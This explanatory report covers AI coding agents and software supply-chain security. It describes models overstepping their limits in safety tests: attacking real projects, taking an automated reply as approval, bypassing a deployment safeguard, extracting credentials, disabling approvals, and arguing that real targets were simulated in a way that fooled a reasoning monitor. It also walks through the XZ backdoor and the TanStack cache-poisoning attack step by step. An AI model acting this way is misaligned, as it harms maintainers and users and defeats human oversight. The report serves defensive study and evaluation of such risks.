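The researchers then looked more closely at the ten scenarios that had most often led to attacks in early testing. Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of these runs. A program always answered with the same sentence, telling it to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated that sentence as permission in 44% of the runs, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. The same mistake could easily happen in a release pipeline if a script answers a coding tool's requests for approval so that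 work can continue overnight.

### Did Astra think it was a game?

Souly and colleagues say the main limitation of their results is that a model may attack because it has recognised the simulation and knows that nobody can be hurt. Astra often wrote that its surroundings might be fake, sometimes gave this as a reason to go ahead, and did so more often than the two older models. They accept that this may explain part of the difference between the models.

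They remain concerned for several reasons. Astra often described the same target as real at one point in a run and simulated at another, and it sometimes attacked a target it had earlier called probably real. Some of the evidence it cited was false. In one run, it called a file fingerprint synthetic, claiming it was 63 characters long, when it had the correct 64. The attacks also broke the rules of the exercise whether or not the target was real.

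*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* (Gooding) reports AISI's first figures from an earlier version of the test, which OpenAI had included in its safety documentation for Astra. Astra attempted supply-chain attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%). AISI then worked to make the simulation more realistic, and the later figure was 29%. If Astra had attacked mainly because the simulation was unconvincing, the figure would probably have fallen. The two versions may differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

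OpenAI and AISI tested the same two models and ranked them in opposite orders. At Astra's launch, OpenAI described a test, built on lessons from the Hugging Face incident, of whether models facing difficult or impossible tasks go beyond their intended scope. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in none. AISI also used very hard tasks with the safeguards off, but found that Astra overstepped more than four times as often as Sol. Neither result can therefore serve as a general measure of how well a model keeps within its limits. A note added to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 9 September also warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

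### A faulty test or a faulty model?

In July, Anthropic at first blamed its incidents mostly on the test, judging them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been told they were offline, so they could "arguably reasonably" take what they found for part of a simulation. Willison took a similar view of the AISI incident. He found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and disabled classifiers. OpenAI likewise said that tests with lowered safeguards measure capability, "not how models ordinarily behave in publicly available deployments".

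There is good evidence for this reading, because models from two companies made much the same mistake in what was apparently the same faulty environment. OpenAI's models also attacked a real website during an exercise run by Irregular, after a misconfiguration connected them to the internet and the fictional target happened to share its name with a real site.

By September, Anthropic had changed its explanation and attributed the incidents to "biased reasoning", meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and to "recklessness", meaning that they were willing to pursue the task even when this could cause harm. It also said that in July it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

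The new evidence came largely from replays. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 at chosen points in the PyPI run, changed what the model could see and compared what it did next. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but had little effect on its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed individual outputs from the run to fresh copies of the model, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system, which suggests that the model was able to interpret the evidence correctly but interpreted it differently when it had a task to finish. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity but describes that evidence as weak.

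AISI reached a similar conclusion about its own incident in October. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that AISI replayed the incident and repeatedly told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate didn't fall. The model often agreed that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out. AISI calls this "motivated reasoning" and points out that the model wrongly argued that real targets were simulated, but never that simulated targets were real. A model that was merely confused would probably have made both kinds of mistake.

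Another reason not to blame the test alone is that models behaved differently in the same situation. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the AISI incident from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack on the GitHub project in 83% of replays, and three other models did so in 0% to 13%. In a simulated version of the PyPI scenario, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

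Both causes were necessary for the real incidents. Had Irregular's machines been offline, Mythos 5 could not have published anything, whatever its disposition. With the same open connection, a model that stopped at the first sign of a real target would have done much less damage. The dispute matters in practice because set-up mistakes tend to recur, so anyone who blames only the test may wrongly expect the problem to disappear once the test is fixed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* describes a later AISI test in which the researchers kept the internet off, but a different misconfiguration gave the models more access to the simulated network than intended. Release pipelines contain similar errors, as Cline found when it revoked the wrong token.

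Most of this evidence comes from organisations studying their own failures. Anthropic trained the models it is judging, and AISI designed the test that went wrong. Anthropic has therefore signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate its four incidents. METR has access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, and Anthropic's employees are allowed to share confidential information with it.

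### From hacking exercises to ordinary coding

The 29% comes from capture-the-flag exercises, so it does not estimate the chance that a coding tool will attack a software project while fixing a bug. These exercises ask the model to attack something, so a supply-chain attack extends the assigned work, whereas in ordinary coding it would be a complete change of activity. The test tasks were also very hard or impossible, while most bug reports have a legitimate solution. Anthropic judges the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use for the first of these reasons, though this is not a measured result.

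Anthropic's first three incidents also happened without safeguards that could have blocked them. Anthropic tested its safeguards on the transcripts and found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a publicly released model, would have blocked all three incidents. The filter that checks autonomous actions in Claude Code would have blocked two. A separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning missed the PyPI case because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

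These safeguards mainly target cyberattacks and plainly dangerous actions. A coding tool that publishes an unapproved version might run the same command as for an approved one. A cyber classifier would probably not stop it, because the command itself is harmless.

The closest evidence on ordinary coding comes from OpenAI, which ran Astra through a simulation of 54,218 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its AI coding tool. Gooding reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times. Astra's rate was about one flag per 1,600 tasks, far below the rate in AISI's simulation, but the two rates measure different things and OpenAI was assessing its own model.

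Some of the flagged cases that Gooding describes involved the boundaries that protect a release, though none was a supply-chain attack. In one, Astra altered a deployment script to get around a production safeguard. In another, it extracted a service's credential and used it to read messages on Slack, the workplace chat program. In a third, it enabled every available action, turned off the approval required for each one, and then set up an automated job. Astra had fewer flags than Sol overall but searched for credentials more often. At Astra's rate, a company that ran 1,000 such tasks a day would see a serious flag every day or two.

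### How much do instructions help?

The rates from these tests don't transfer to coding, but the experiments in which researchers changed only what they told the model still help show how instructions affect its behavior.

| Model and setting | What the researchers added | Effect on overstepping | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, early simulation | An explicit ban on using the internet | Fell from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500 | Gooding |
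| GPT-6 Astra, later simulation, ten most tempting scenarios | A sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope | Fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 | Souly and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.7, replays of its attack on a real company | Clues that nobody had authorised the attack | Fell significantly | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5, replays of the PyPI run | Clearer signs that the internet was real | Little change until the evidence was unambiguous | Anthropic |
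| Claude Mythos 5, replays of the AISI incident | Statements that the target was a real person unconnected with the test | No fall | The Indian Express |

Clear instructions about what was allowed had a large effect, and they take little effort to write. A maintainer who wants a coding tool never to publish should tell it so rather than assume it will infer this from the task. Information that a target was real did much less to restrain Mythos 5. The rows involve different models, so the difference could come from either the wording or the model.

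Even with the most successful instruction, attacks occurred in 4 of 49 runs. That is a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 19%, or wider if repeated runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike. Instructions can also be false. Anthropic's prompt said there was no internet access, and Mythos 5 used that false statement to explain away evidence to the contrary. A coding tool told that it is working in a test project could make the same mistake if someone has connected that project to the real registry.

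The tests may understate the danger to a release pipeline in one respect. Mythos 5 had to find an email provider before it could open a PyPI account, and many of Astra's simulated attacks stalled at registration. A coding tool running inside a release job wouldn't face these obstacles, because the job already has a publish token, or can obtain a temporary credential, to publish under a name that users trust.

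## Can review catch a harmful change?

AISI's most serious incident ended when a maintainer refused the model's code, so review can sometimes stop a harmful change. How well it protects depends partly on how carefully the reviewer reads the code and partly on whether that same code is what finally runs.

### What a pull request leaves out

A pull request shows the proposed change to the source code, usually as lines added and removed. The software that reaches users also depends on things that a pull request shows poorly or not at all:

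- **Dependencies.** The change shows a package's name and perhaps its version, but not the code inside it.
- **Generated and binary files.** A reviewer can see that these files changed, but can rarely judge them by reading.
- **Workflow settings.** These are readable text, but their effect depends on scripts, secrets and permissions that may be somewhere else.
- **The built package.** The pipeline makes it after the review.

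The best-known case of harmful code outside the reviewed source is the back door in XZ Utils, a set of file-compression programs that most Linux systems include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan worked on the project for about two years and became a co-maintainer who could make releases. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, which contained the back door. On some Linux systems, the remote-login program loaded the XZ library, and the back door let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on the machine.

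Jia Tan hid the back door in two places. The malicious code was in the public source, but as compressed data inside files that looked like test samples, so a reviewer would have seen only some new binary test files. The script that unpacked this code and added it to the library during a build was only in the release archive, which Linux distributions downloaded. Someone could therefore have read every line of every commit without seeing the step that activated the back door. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the back door in late March because remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. By then the two versions had mostly reached only test editions of Linux.

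Since 2024, more packages have come with signed records of the source and workflow that produced them, which makes an altered release archive easier to notice. AI models can also now do some of the work of winning a maintainer's trust, as Mythos 5 tried to do with fake identities. An AI reviewer now often reads a change before any person does. But according to *Files excluded from GitHub Copilot code review*, GitHub's AI reviewer ignores dependency management files, log files, SVG images, and files in the usual locations for generated code or copies of other people's code.

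One of the excluded files is package-lock.json, which lists the exact version of every package a JavaScript project installs, including the dependencies of its dependencies. PromptMink's malicious packages were dependencies of the bait packages, so a reviewer would have been most likely to see their names in a file of this kind. Two other excluded files, next.config.js and jest.config.js, hold settings but are also programs that run during a build or a test. A project that relies on Copilot's review still needs a person to read changes to these files.

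### How much human review is left

AI tools have increased the amount of code that people have to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use.

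A study by He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after they began using AI. Developers started at different times, so those whose use of AI didn't change in a given month showed what would probably have happened anyway. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2. In their main estimate, the researchers attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI. The rest includes changes that affected the whole company. The tools weren't assigned at random, so the researchers are more confident of the direction of the effect than of its size.

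The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and the company relied increasingly on AI review.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier level | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
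| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. If the earlier levels all refer to early 2025, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold (3.1 × 32% ÷ 11%). Review became thinner across the company, but pull requests that it labelled as AI-authored were no less likely to get a human review than others by the same author in the same month, after accounting for size. They also drew slightly more human comments.

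The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly, which He and colleagues see as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they warn that such measures miss many defects. These measures are even less informative about deliberate harm. A merge rate measures how often changes are accepted, so it is a poor guide to quality if review has become more lenient. A revert happens only after someone notices a problem, and the author of a back door tries to keep it from being noticed. The XZ back door was publicly available for about five weeks before anyone had a reason to revert it.

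The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI, so its figures may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public projects from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. It counts a pull request as reviewed if someone other than the author gave it a formal review. The review rate for changes with no trace of AI stayed at about 80% from early 2024 onwards. The rate for changes with a trace of AI was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so a few very prolific people probably account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many AI agents at once, the rate was already only about 50% before such agents came into use, and it then fell below 30%.

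*On Autopilot?* (2026) found much less review in open-source projects. Of the merged AI-assisted pull requests, 79% received no review or comment from anyone but the contributor. AI-assisted pull requests from people with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. For security, newcomers' changes should get more scrutiny, because maintainers know least about newcomers.

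### What reading every line would cost

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript and installs npm packages, with more than 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to port it from the programming language Zig to Rust. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and the port took 11 days in May 2026, or about 48,700 lines a day.

Suppose a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour for eight hours a day. Each day's porting would take this person about 122 hours to read, so keeping up would have required about 15 full-time reviewers. One person would need about 33 working weeks to read all 535,496 lines. The finished change added even more, 1,009,272 lines, which would take about 63 weeks. Anyone comparing the new code with the old would have to read the Zig version too. Even at twice the reading speed, one person's full review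 would take far longer than the port itself.

Sumner instead read "a lot of the code" and relied on automated checks for the rest. Bun's existing test suite makes more than a million checks. It is written in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version unchanged, and all of it had to pass on six platforms before he merged the change. At least two copies of Claude also reviewed each piece of work. They saw only the change, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong.

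Sumner reports that the port introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and then broke), all since fixed, and that the new version fixes 128 bugs in the old one. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes the model he used, so he is not a neutral judge.

The port is good evidence that a very large AI-written change can work without anyone reading all of it, but weaker evidence that such a change is safe from sabotage. Tests check that a program does what it should, and a back door that doesn't change normal behaviour can pass all of them. Reviewers can also compare a port with the original program, which they can't do with a new feature.

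### How often reviewers miss problems

Most of the available figures concern ordinary bugs. Qodo's *Announcing $70M in Series B funding* cites Capers Jones's analysis of more than 12,000 software projects, in which formal reviews found 60–65% of hidden defects and informal reviews found less than half. Morph's *GitHub Copilot Code Review* (2026) reports that GitHub's AI reviewer found 36.7% of the real problems in a benchmark of 747,570 reviews.

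Morph also gives an F1 score of 44.5%. This score combines recall, R, with precision, P, the share of comments that identify a real problem:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Solving for P gives about 56%, so roughly 44 of every 100 comments were false alarms or of little value. Qodo and Morph both sell AI coding products, so their figures need independent confirmation.

The bugs in these reviews were accidental, so the detection rate for deliberately harmful code could be higher or lower. A reviewer may find a back door easier to recognise than a bug, for instance if a date library suddenly opens a network connection. But attackers try to make harmful code look ordinary, which could make it harder to spot.

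AISI's tests provide little evidence about whether review can catch a harmful change. An AI model played the maintainer in its simulation, and one real maintainer's refusal isn't enough to estimate a detection rate, let alone a false-alarm rate.

### Why a small miss rate isn't enough

An example with invented figures shows what even a good reviewer can achieve. Suppose that review misses 5% of harmful changes, so the miss rate is m = 0.05. If an attacker makes n independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

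1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

With 20 attempts, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64, or 64%.

Now suppose the project adds another reviewer who also misses 5% of harmful changes, and either reviewer can block a change. The benefit depends on c, the chance that the new reviewer misses a change that the original reviewer missed. Together they miss a proportion m × c of harmful changes.

| Additional reviewer | c | Combined miss rate | Chance that one of 20 attempts passes |
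|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5% | 64% |
| Fully independent | 5% | 0.25% | 5% |
| Shares half the blind spots | 50% | 2.5% | 40% |
| Shares nearly all the blind spots | 90% | 4.5% | 60% |

All the additional reviewers in the table are equally good on their own. A project that chooses one only for a high detection rate may gain very little.

The attempts may not be independent in practice. Maintainers who catch one may block its author and look harder at the next, which lowers the risk, but an attacker may also learn from each refusal. Attackers can also test code on an AI reviewer before submitting it, as Pezo warned about package descriptions. If they do, the harmful changes a project receives will mostly be ones the model misses, so its average miss rate will greatly understate the risk.

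Additional reviewers also raise more false alarms. Suppose each reviewer wrongly flags 2% of harmless changes, and a project receives 10,000 harmless changes for every harmful one. One reviewer would raise about 200 false alarms for each harmful change, and two independent reviewers would raise almost 400. Someone has to investigate them all, and a person who has dismissed several hundred false alarms may well dismiss the real one.

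### AI reviewers and shared blind spots

Adding another AI review is cheap. GitHub estimates that Copilot's "Lite" reviews typically use $0.05 to $1 worth of credits and its "Balanced" reviews $0.25 to $5. It is harder to find an AI reviewer that misses different things from the first.

Sumner's reviewers had some independence because they didn't see the author's reasoning. Anthropic's replays of the PyPI incident suggest this helps, since fresh copies of Mythos 5 recognised a real system much more readily than the copy that had a task to finish. Sumner also describes bugs his reviewers caught, including one that would have freed the same memory twice. But the reviewers and the author were all Claude, so a gap in the model's knowledge could affect all of them.

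The regressions in the port are consistent with such gaps. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, an assertion (a check that some condition holds) in Bun's Zig code also carried out a necessary step. Zig ran that step in every version of the program, but Rust removes the similar-looking assertion from release versions, which removed the step too. Another regression came from a value that a code comment described as a stand-in. It cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. By Sumner's account, two AI reviewers had checked every line. He doesn't say how many mistakes they caught in total, so their miss rate is unknown.

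Reviewers from different companies may share fewer blind spots. In *I Pointed Copilot, CodeRabbit, and Claude Sub-Agents at the Same 30 PRs*, Imoto found that three AI reviewers agreed on only 22%. This was one developer's informal test on a single service. Low agreement could mean that the tools find different problems, which would be useful, or that they raise different false alarms.

GitHub has also started combining AI reviewers. In an announcement of 30 November, reproduced in Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026), GitHub calls the reviewers in its new version of Copilot code review "independent". Independence has a stricter meaning in the calculation above, where one reviewer's misses don't make another's more likely. Running reviewers separately doesn't guarantee this, particularly if they use the same or similar models.

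The change under review can also influence an AI reviewer. Projects can give Copilot review instructions in files such as AGENTS.md, which Copilot reads from the branch containing the proposed change, according to GitHub. This lets developers test new instructions before merging them, but it also lets a pull request change the instructions Copilot uses to review it. Under Biba's strict rules, a reviewer that follows instructions from a low-trust branch deserves no more trust than the branch.

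### When an approval doesn't cover what runs

Even a careful approval can fail if it covers too few files. Hossen (2026) studied approvals for running a deployment, a release or a command in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*. These approvals often cover one file, such as a workflow, but the run also reads other files in the project. A workflow might contain only the instruction to deploy, while another file sets the deployed software's permissions. If someone edits that other file after the approval, a check that the approved file is unchanged will still pass.

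Hossen examined 5,251 commits in 20 public projects. Of these, 542 changed a file that the run reads, and 296 of the 542 (54.6%) left the approved file untouched. These commits were all ordinary development, with no attacker involved. The 95% interval for the percentage is wide, from 35.6% to 70.6%, and one project accounts for 130 of the 296 commits. Hossen chose projects in which the approved file relies on others, so the result doesn't describe projects in general.

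In a local copy of one project, Hossen changed a single line in a settings file, which lowered the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero. The approved policy file that used this setting stayed the same, and a check on that file passed.

AI coding tools create more opportunities to change code that has already been approved. In the two tools that Hossen studied, Codex CLI and Claude Code, a user can give standing permission for a command, and the tool then checks only whether the command's text matches. If the command runs a script, the permission still applies after the tool has rewritten the script. Some release workflows have a similar gap. After a reviewer approves a branch, the workflow fetches it by name and runs whatever it contains by then.

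One remedy is to approve a specific commit and run only that commit. This covers every file in the project, but any later edit ends the approval, so it doesn't suit permissions that need to last. For those, Hossen proposes covering every file that the run is configured to read. An approval is sound if it covers all of those files, and exact if it also covers no others. A standing approval of this kind would have needed renewal after 542 of the 5,251 commits, or about one in ten.

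Someone still has to work out which files belong in A, and Hossen tested whether the coding tools could do it. The tools produced 62 records that could cover a set of files. Of these, 61 had the correct fingerprint for their files, and 59 covered all the necessary files. But in 16 runs of the same cloud deployment task, the tools chose five different sets of files. Two of Claude Code's records looked as valid as the others but left out all 42 files that defined what the deployment would create.

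Hossen therefore recommends that the program enforcing the approval compute the fingerprint itself. The list of files should come from a source that program can check, such as a deployment tool's record of what it has read or a list that people have reviewed. An AI tool's list can serve as a suggestion. This method covers only files in the project, so it would not detect changes to a package that the run downloads or later changes to a release archive.

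### Who may approve what

GitHub offers some of these remedies as settings. The simplest cancels an approval when the code changes. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), new commits cancel any approval Copilot has given. By default, though, Copilot doesn't review the new commits unless someone asks. If it left only comments the first time, as it normally does, there is no approval to cancel, and the project may merge code that Copilot never examined.

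Projects can also require separate owners for sensitive files. GitHub's *December '25 enterprise roundup* (2025) lists a feature that requires review by particular teams. A project could use it to have people who understand the release process review every change to its workflow files. Hossen's results suggest that these owners should also cover the scripts and settings that workflows use, because a rule that covered only the approved files would have flagged 246 of the 542 relevant commits. AI instruction files and lists of dependencies need owners for the reasons given above.

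A required review does little if the author can remove an objection. The newsletter Main Branch reports that anyone with write access to a GitHub project could once dismiss a review that was blocking a change. Administrators can now limit this to specific people, teams or apps, but they have to turn the restriction on.

The person who asks an AI tool for a change shouldn't be the only one who approves it. GitHub has such a rule for its own coding agent, but it applies only in projects that require approvals, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. In any other project, a maintainer with merge rights can ask for a change and merge it without anyone else's approval.

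Two changes in 2026 complicate the rule. In late August, GitHub (2026) allowed Copilot to automatically review pull requests from bots, including its own coding agent. On 1 September, it allowed administrators to count Copilot's approval towards the required number. This setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. GitHub's announcement includes no error rate for these approvals and no exception for code that Copilot's own agent wrote. Before turning the setting on, administrators should check whether it lets Copilot approve such code. If it does, one person could commission a change from Copilot and have Copilot supply the only approval, with no other person reading the code.

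A project with only one maintainer can't easily follow the rule. If it requires an approval for Copilot's work, the maintainer has to find another person to give it. The maintainer could instead drop the requirement or accept an AI reviewer's approval, but would then be the only person who might catch a harmful change.

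## What do a signature and a provenance record prove?

A provenance record connects the source code that reviewers approve with the package that users install. It names the source, workflow and builder that produced the package and carries a signature that anyone can check. Attackers still published dozens of harmful packages with valid provenance in 2026 by getting the projects' own release jobs to produce both the package and the record.

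### How a job signs without keeping a key

npm's provenance records rely on Sigstore, a free, open-source signing service. A project that signs with a permanent key has to store it somewhere, and a thief who copies it can go on signing until someone notices. Sigstore instead gives each job a certificate that expires after ten minutes. For the date library, the steps would be:

1. The release job asks GitHub for an OIDC token. GitHub signs the token, which identifies the project, the workflow, the branch, the commit and the particular run.
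2. The job creates a new pair of keys. It sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, the part of Sigstore that issues certificates.
3. Fulcio checks GitHub's signature on the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to that workflow.
4. The job computes the package's hash, or fingerprint. It signs a statement that links this hash to the source and workflow, then discards the private key.
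5. The job sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public log, which records the time.
6. npm checks the record and stores it with the package.

The logged time lets someone check years later that the job signed while its certificate was still valid. Maintainers can also search the log for releases in their project's name that they don't recognise. To make entries hard to alter secretly, Rekor hashes them in pairs, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single hash remains. A change to any entry would change that final hash. Proving that an entry belongs to a log of n entries takes about log₂ n hashes, or roughly 30 for a billion.

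GitHub supplies the facts about the run, but the package hash comes from the job itself. Neither GitHub nor Sigstore checks the package's contents, so hostile code running in the job can sign a package of its own. It can usually upload that package too, because npm exchanges an OIDC token from the same job for a short-lived publishing credential.

### What to compare the record with

A simplified record for the date library might contain these fields:

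| Field | Example | What a consumer should compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Package | date-library 2.4.1 | The name and version requested |
| Package hash | 9f3c…a1 | A hash computed from the downloaded file |
| Repository | github.com/example/date-library | The project's official repository, preferably by its permanent ID number |
| Commit | 4b1e…07 | A reviewed commit on the release branch |
| Workflow | release.yml on the main branch | The workflow that built earlier releases, including its contents |
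| Builder | A runner hosted by GitHub | A builder the consumer has decided to trust |
| Run | A link to the pipeline run | The outcome of that run |

A program can check the signature and the hash without any information about the project. To check most of the other fields, it needs expected values from sources outside the record, such as the project's documentation or earlier releases.

A flaw in trusted publishing showed why the ID number matters. npm identified a project's repository only by name, according to Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026). If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, anyone could claim the old name and publish new versions of the package from there. Bloom Security, which discovered the flaw, tried this on its own packages and obtained a valid provenance record naming the attacker's repository. A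 consumer who compared only names could have seen a match because of the reused name, but GitHub's permanent ID number for the repository would have been different. GitHub announced a fix on 2 October, and it is unknown whether anyone had exploited the flaw.

### The SLSA build levels

SLSA grades builds on three levels:

| Build level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A provenance record shows how the package was built | Against mistakes and poor documentation |
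| 2 | A hosted build platform generates a signed record | Against tampering after the build |
| 3 | The platform is also hardened, so that builds can't affect one another or reach the signing key | Against tampering during the build |

A Level 1 record is easy to forge. At Level 2, an attacker who registers an impostor package can't produce a record that names the genuine project's repository, so a consumer who checks the repository can reject the package. But Level 2 doesn't require the platform to protect a build from other builds. SLSA adds three isolation rules at Level 3:

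- one build must not be able to plant false entries in a cache that another build uses;
- a build must not be able to reach the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance;
- one build must not be able to persist into, or influence, the environment of a later build.

These rules change whom a consumer has to trust. At Level 2, anyone who can influence the project's pipeline can compromise the record, while Level 3 requires the platform to generate or verify every field. Projects on GitHub can reach Level 3 by building through a shared workflow instead of writing their own, but consumers then have to trust whoever controls it.

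A consumer can't determine the SLSA level from a valid signature alone. Someone first has to assess the build platform. SLSA describes how consumers can then accept that platform's signing key as evidence of a given level.

SLSA Level 3 should prevent false provenance records, such as one that names a different repository or commit. Even on a Level 3 platform, though, an attacker who gets malicious code into the source can obtain a trusted record for the resulting package. *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a set of slides for a security talk, therefore proposes a practical test that is slightly too strict, since a platform fails it if an attacker who fully controls a build job can still produce a trusted record.

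### The TanStack attack

TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for building web applications. One of them has more than 12 million weekly downloads, according to the security company Socket, cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, two per package, in less than six minutes. TanStack's *Postmortem* gives a detailed timeline in UTC.

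The attacker began on 10 May by copying one of TanStack's GitHub repositories and renaming the copy to make it harder to find. They added a file of about 30,000 lines to the copy. At 10:49 the next morning, they opened a pull request that they described as an unfinished simplification of some build code.

TanStack's main tests never ran on the attacker's pull request, because GitHub held them until a maintainer approved them and nobody did. But another workflow, which measured the size of the built library, used a trigger called `pull_request_target`. This trigger skips the approval and runs the workflow in the main project's security context. The workflow fetched the proposed code and built it, which ran the attacker's program.

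That job didn't have permission to publish. Its author had tried to limit it to read-only access because it handled outsiders' code, but GitHub's permission settings don't control whether a job can save to the cache. The attacker reached the release job through the cache, as in the attack on Cline that Khan described. At 11:29, the size-measuring job saved the attacker's altered files under the key that the release job would look for. Two minutes later, the attacker replaced the proposed change with a copy of the main branch and closed the pull request, so anyone who opened it after that saw no changed files.

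The altered files remained in the cache until the evening. At 19:15, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release job. The job restored the files from the cache and ran them during the build. The malware then extracted an OIDC token from the runner's memory and used it to upload the first set of packages at 19:20. Another routine merge had already started a second release run, and the malware used that run to upload the second set at 19:26. The workflow's own publishing step never ran, because the tests had failed.

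Every malicious version had a valid provenance record naming the correct repository, workflow and branch. Of the comparisons in the table above, only the one involving the run's outcome would have shown a problem. The record correctly identified the job, but the package contained code that was not in the project's source.

The malware stole credentials from machines that installed the packages and used those credentials to publish infected versions of the victims' own packages. The attack infected more than 170 packages in total, according to SLSA. It also reached the monitoring company Grafana Labs the same day. Grafana Labs' *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* reports that the security firm Mandiant found no evidence of tampering with code delivered to users.

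### The build was Level 2

Early reports overstated the protection behind these records. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) quotes a researcher at StepSecurity, a pipeline security company, who said the packages carried valid Build Level 3 provenance. The SLSA maintainers corrected this, explaining that npm's built-in provenance meets Level 2 and that the attack violated all three Level 3 isolation rules. One job altered a cache that another used, the release build exposed its signing identity, and the attacker's code persisted from one run to the next.

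They conclude that a Level 3 platform would have prevented the cache poisoning. They have an interest in defending their own standard, but TanStack's timeline supports their conclusion, since the attacker's code reached the release job only through the cache. Even a security specialist misjudged the record's level, which shows how easily a consumer can overestimate what a valid record proves.

The maintainers also point out that both publishing runs failed. The usual SLSA verification tools don't check whether a run succeeded, but a separate alert for packages published from failed runs could have exposed the attack within minutes. By TanStack's timeline, the first run ended eight seconds after the first uploads, more than five minutes before the second set appeared. TanStack had no such alert and learned of the attack from an outside researcher at about 19:50.

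This check would have worked partly by luck, because the malware happened to break the tests. TanStack says a more careful attacker could have published unnoticed for hours longer. An alert for failed runs is still worth having because it takes little effort, but an attacker who knows about it can try to keep the tests passing.

In June 2026, GitHub restricted how less trusted workflows can alter caches they share with other workflows. This addresses the route into TanStack's release job, but some attackers don't need a cache. In August, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten malicious versions of a code-generation package, all with valid provenance. A job with permission to request an OIDC token had installed the contents of an outsider's pull request, so the outsider's code was already inside a job that could publish.

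### An AI tool inside the build

The program used in the TanStack attack got in through an ordinary workflow and didn't need a language model to run it. TanStack's account doesn't report an AI coding tool at the point of entry. But an AI tool that can run commands during a release build has the same access that program had.

On GitHub, permission to request an OIDC token applies to the whole job, not just its publishing step. As TanStack found, any code that runs in the job can use that permission to publish. A maintainer who adds an AI tool to a release workflow to repair failing tests might unintentionally let it upload a package. The tool could request a token the same way the publishing step does, without searching the runner's memory.

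If an AI tool in a workflow job published a package because of an injected instruction or its own error, the provenance record would still name the correct repository and workflow. A consumer couldn't tell from the record which program in the job had uploaded the package or why.

A Level 3 platform would keep an AI tool away from the platform's signing key and prevent it from affecting later builds. It would not stop a tool with legitimate access to the build's files from changing the package the build produces. Projects can avoid that risk by running the AI tool in an earlier, separate job and sending its edits through review, so that the release job runs no AI tool.

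### GHAPPIER and a malicious commit

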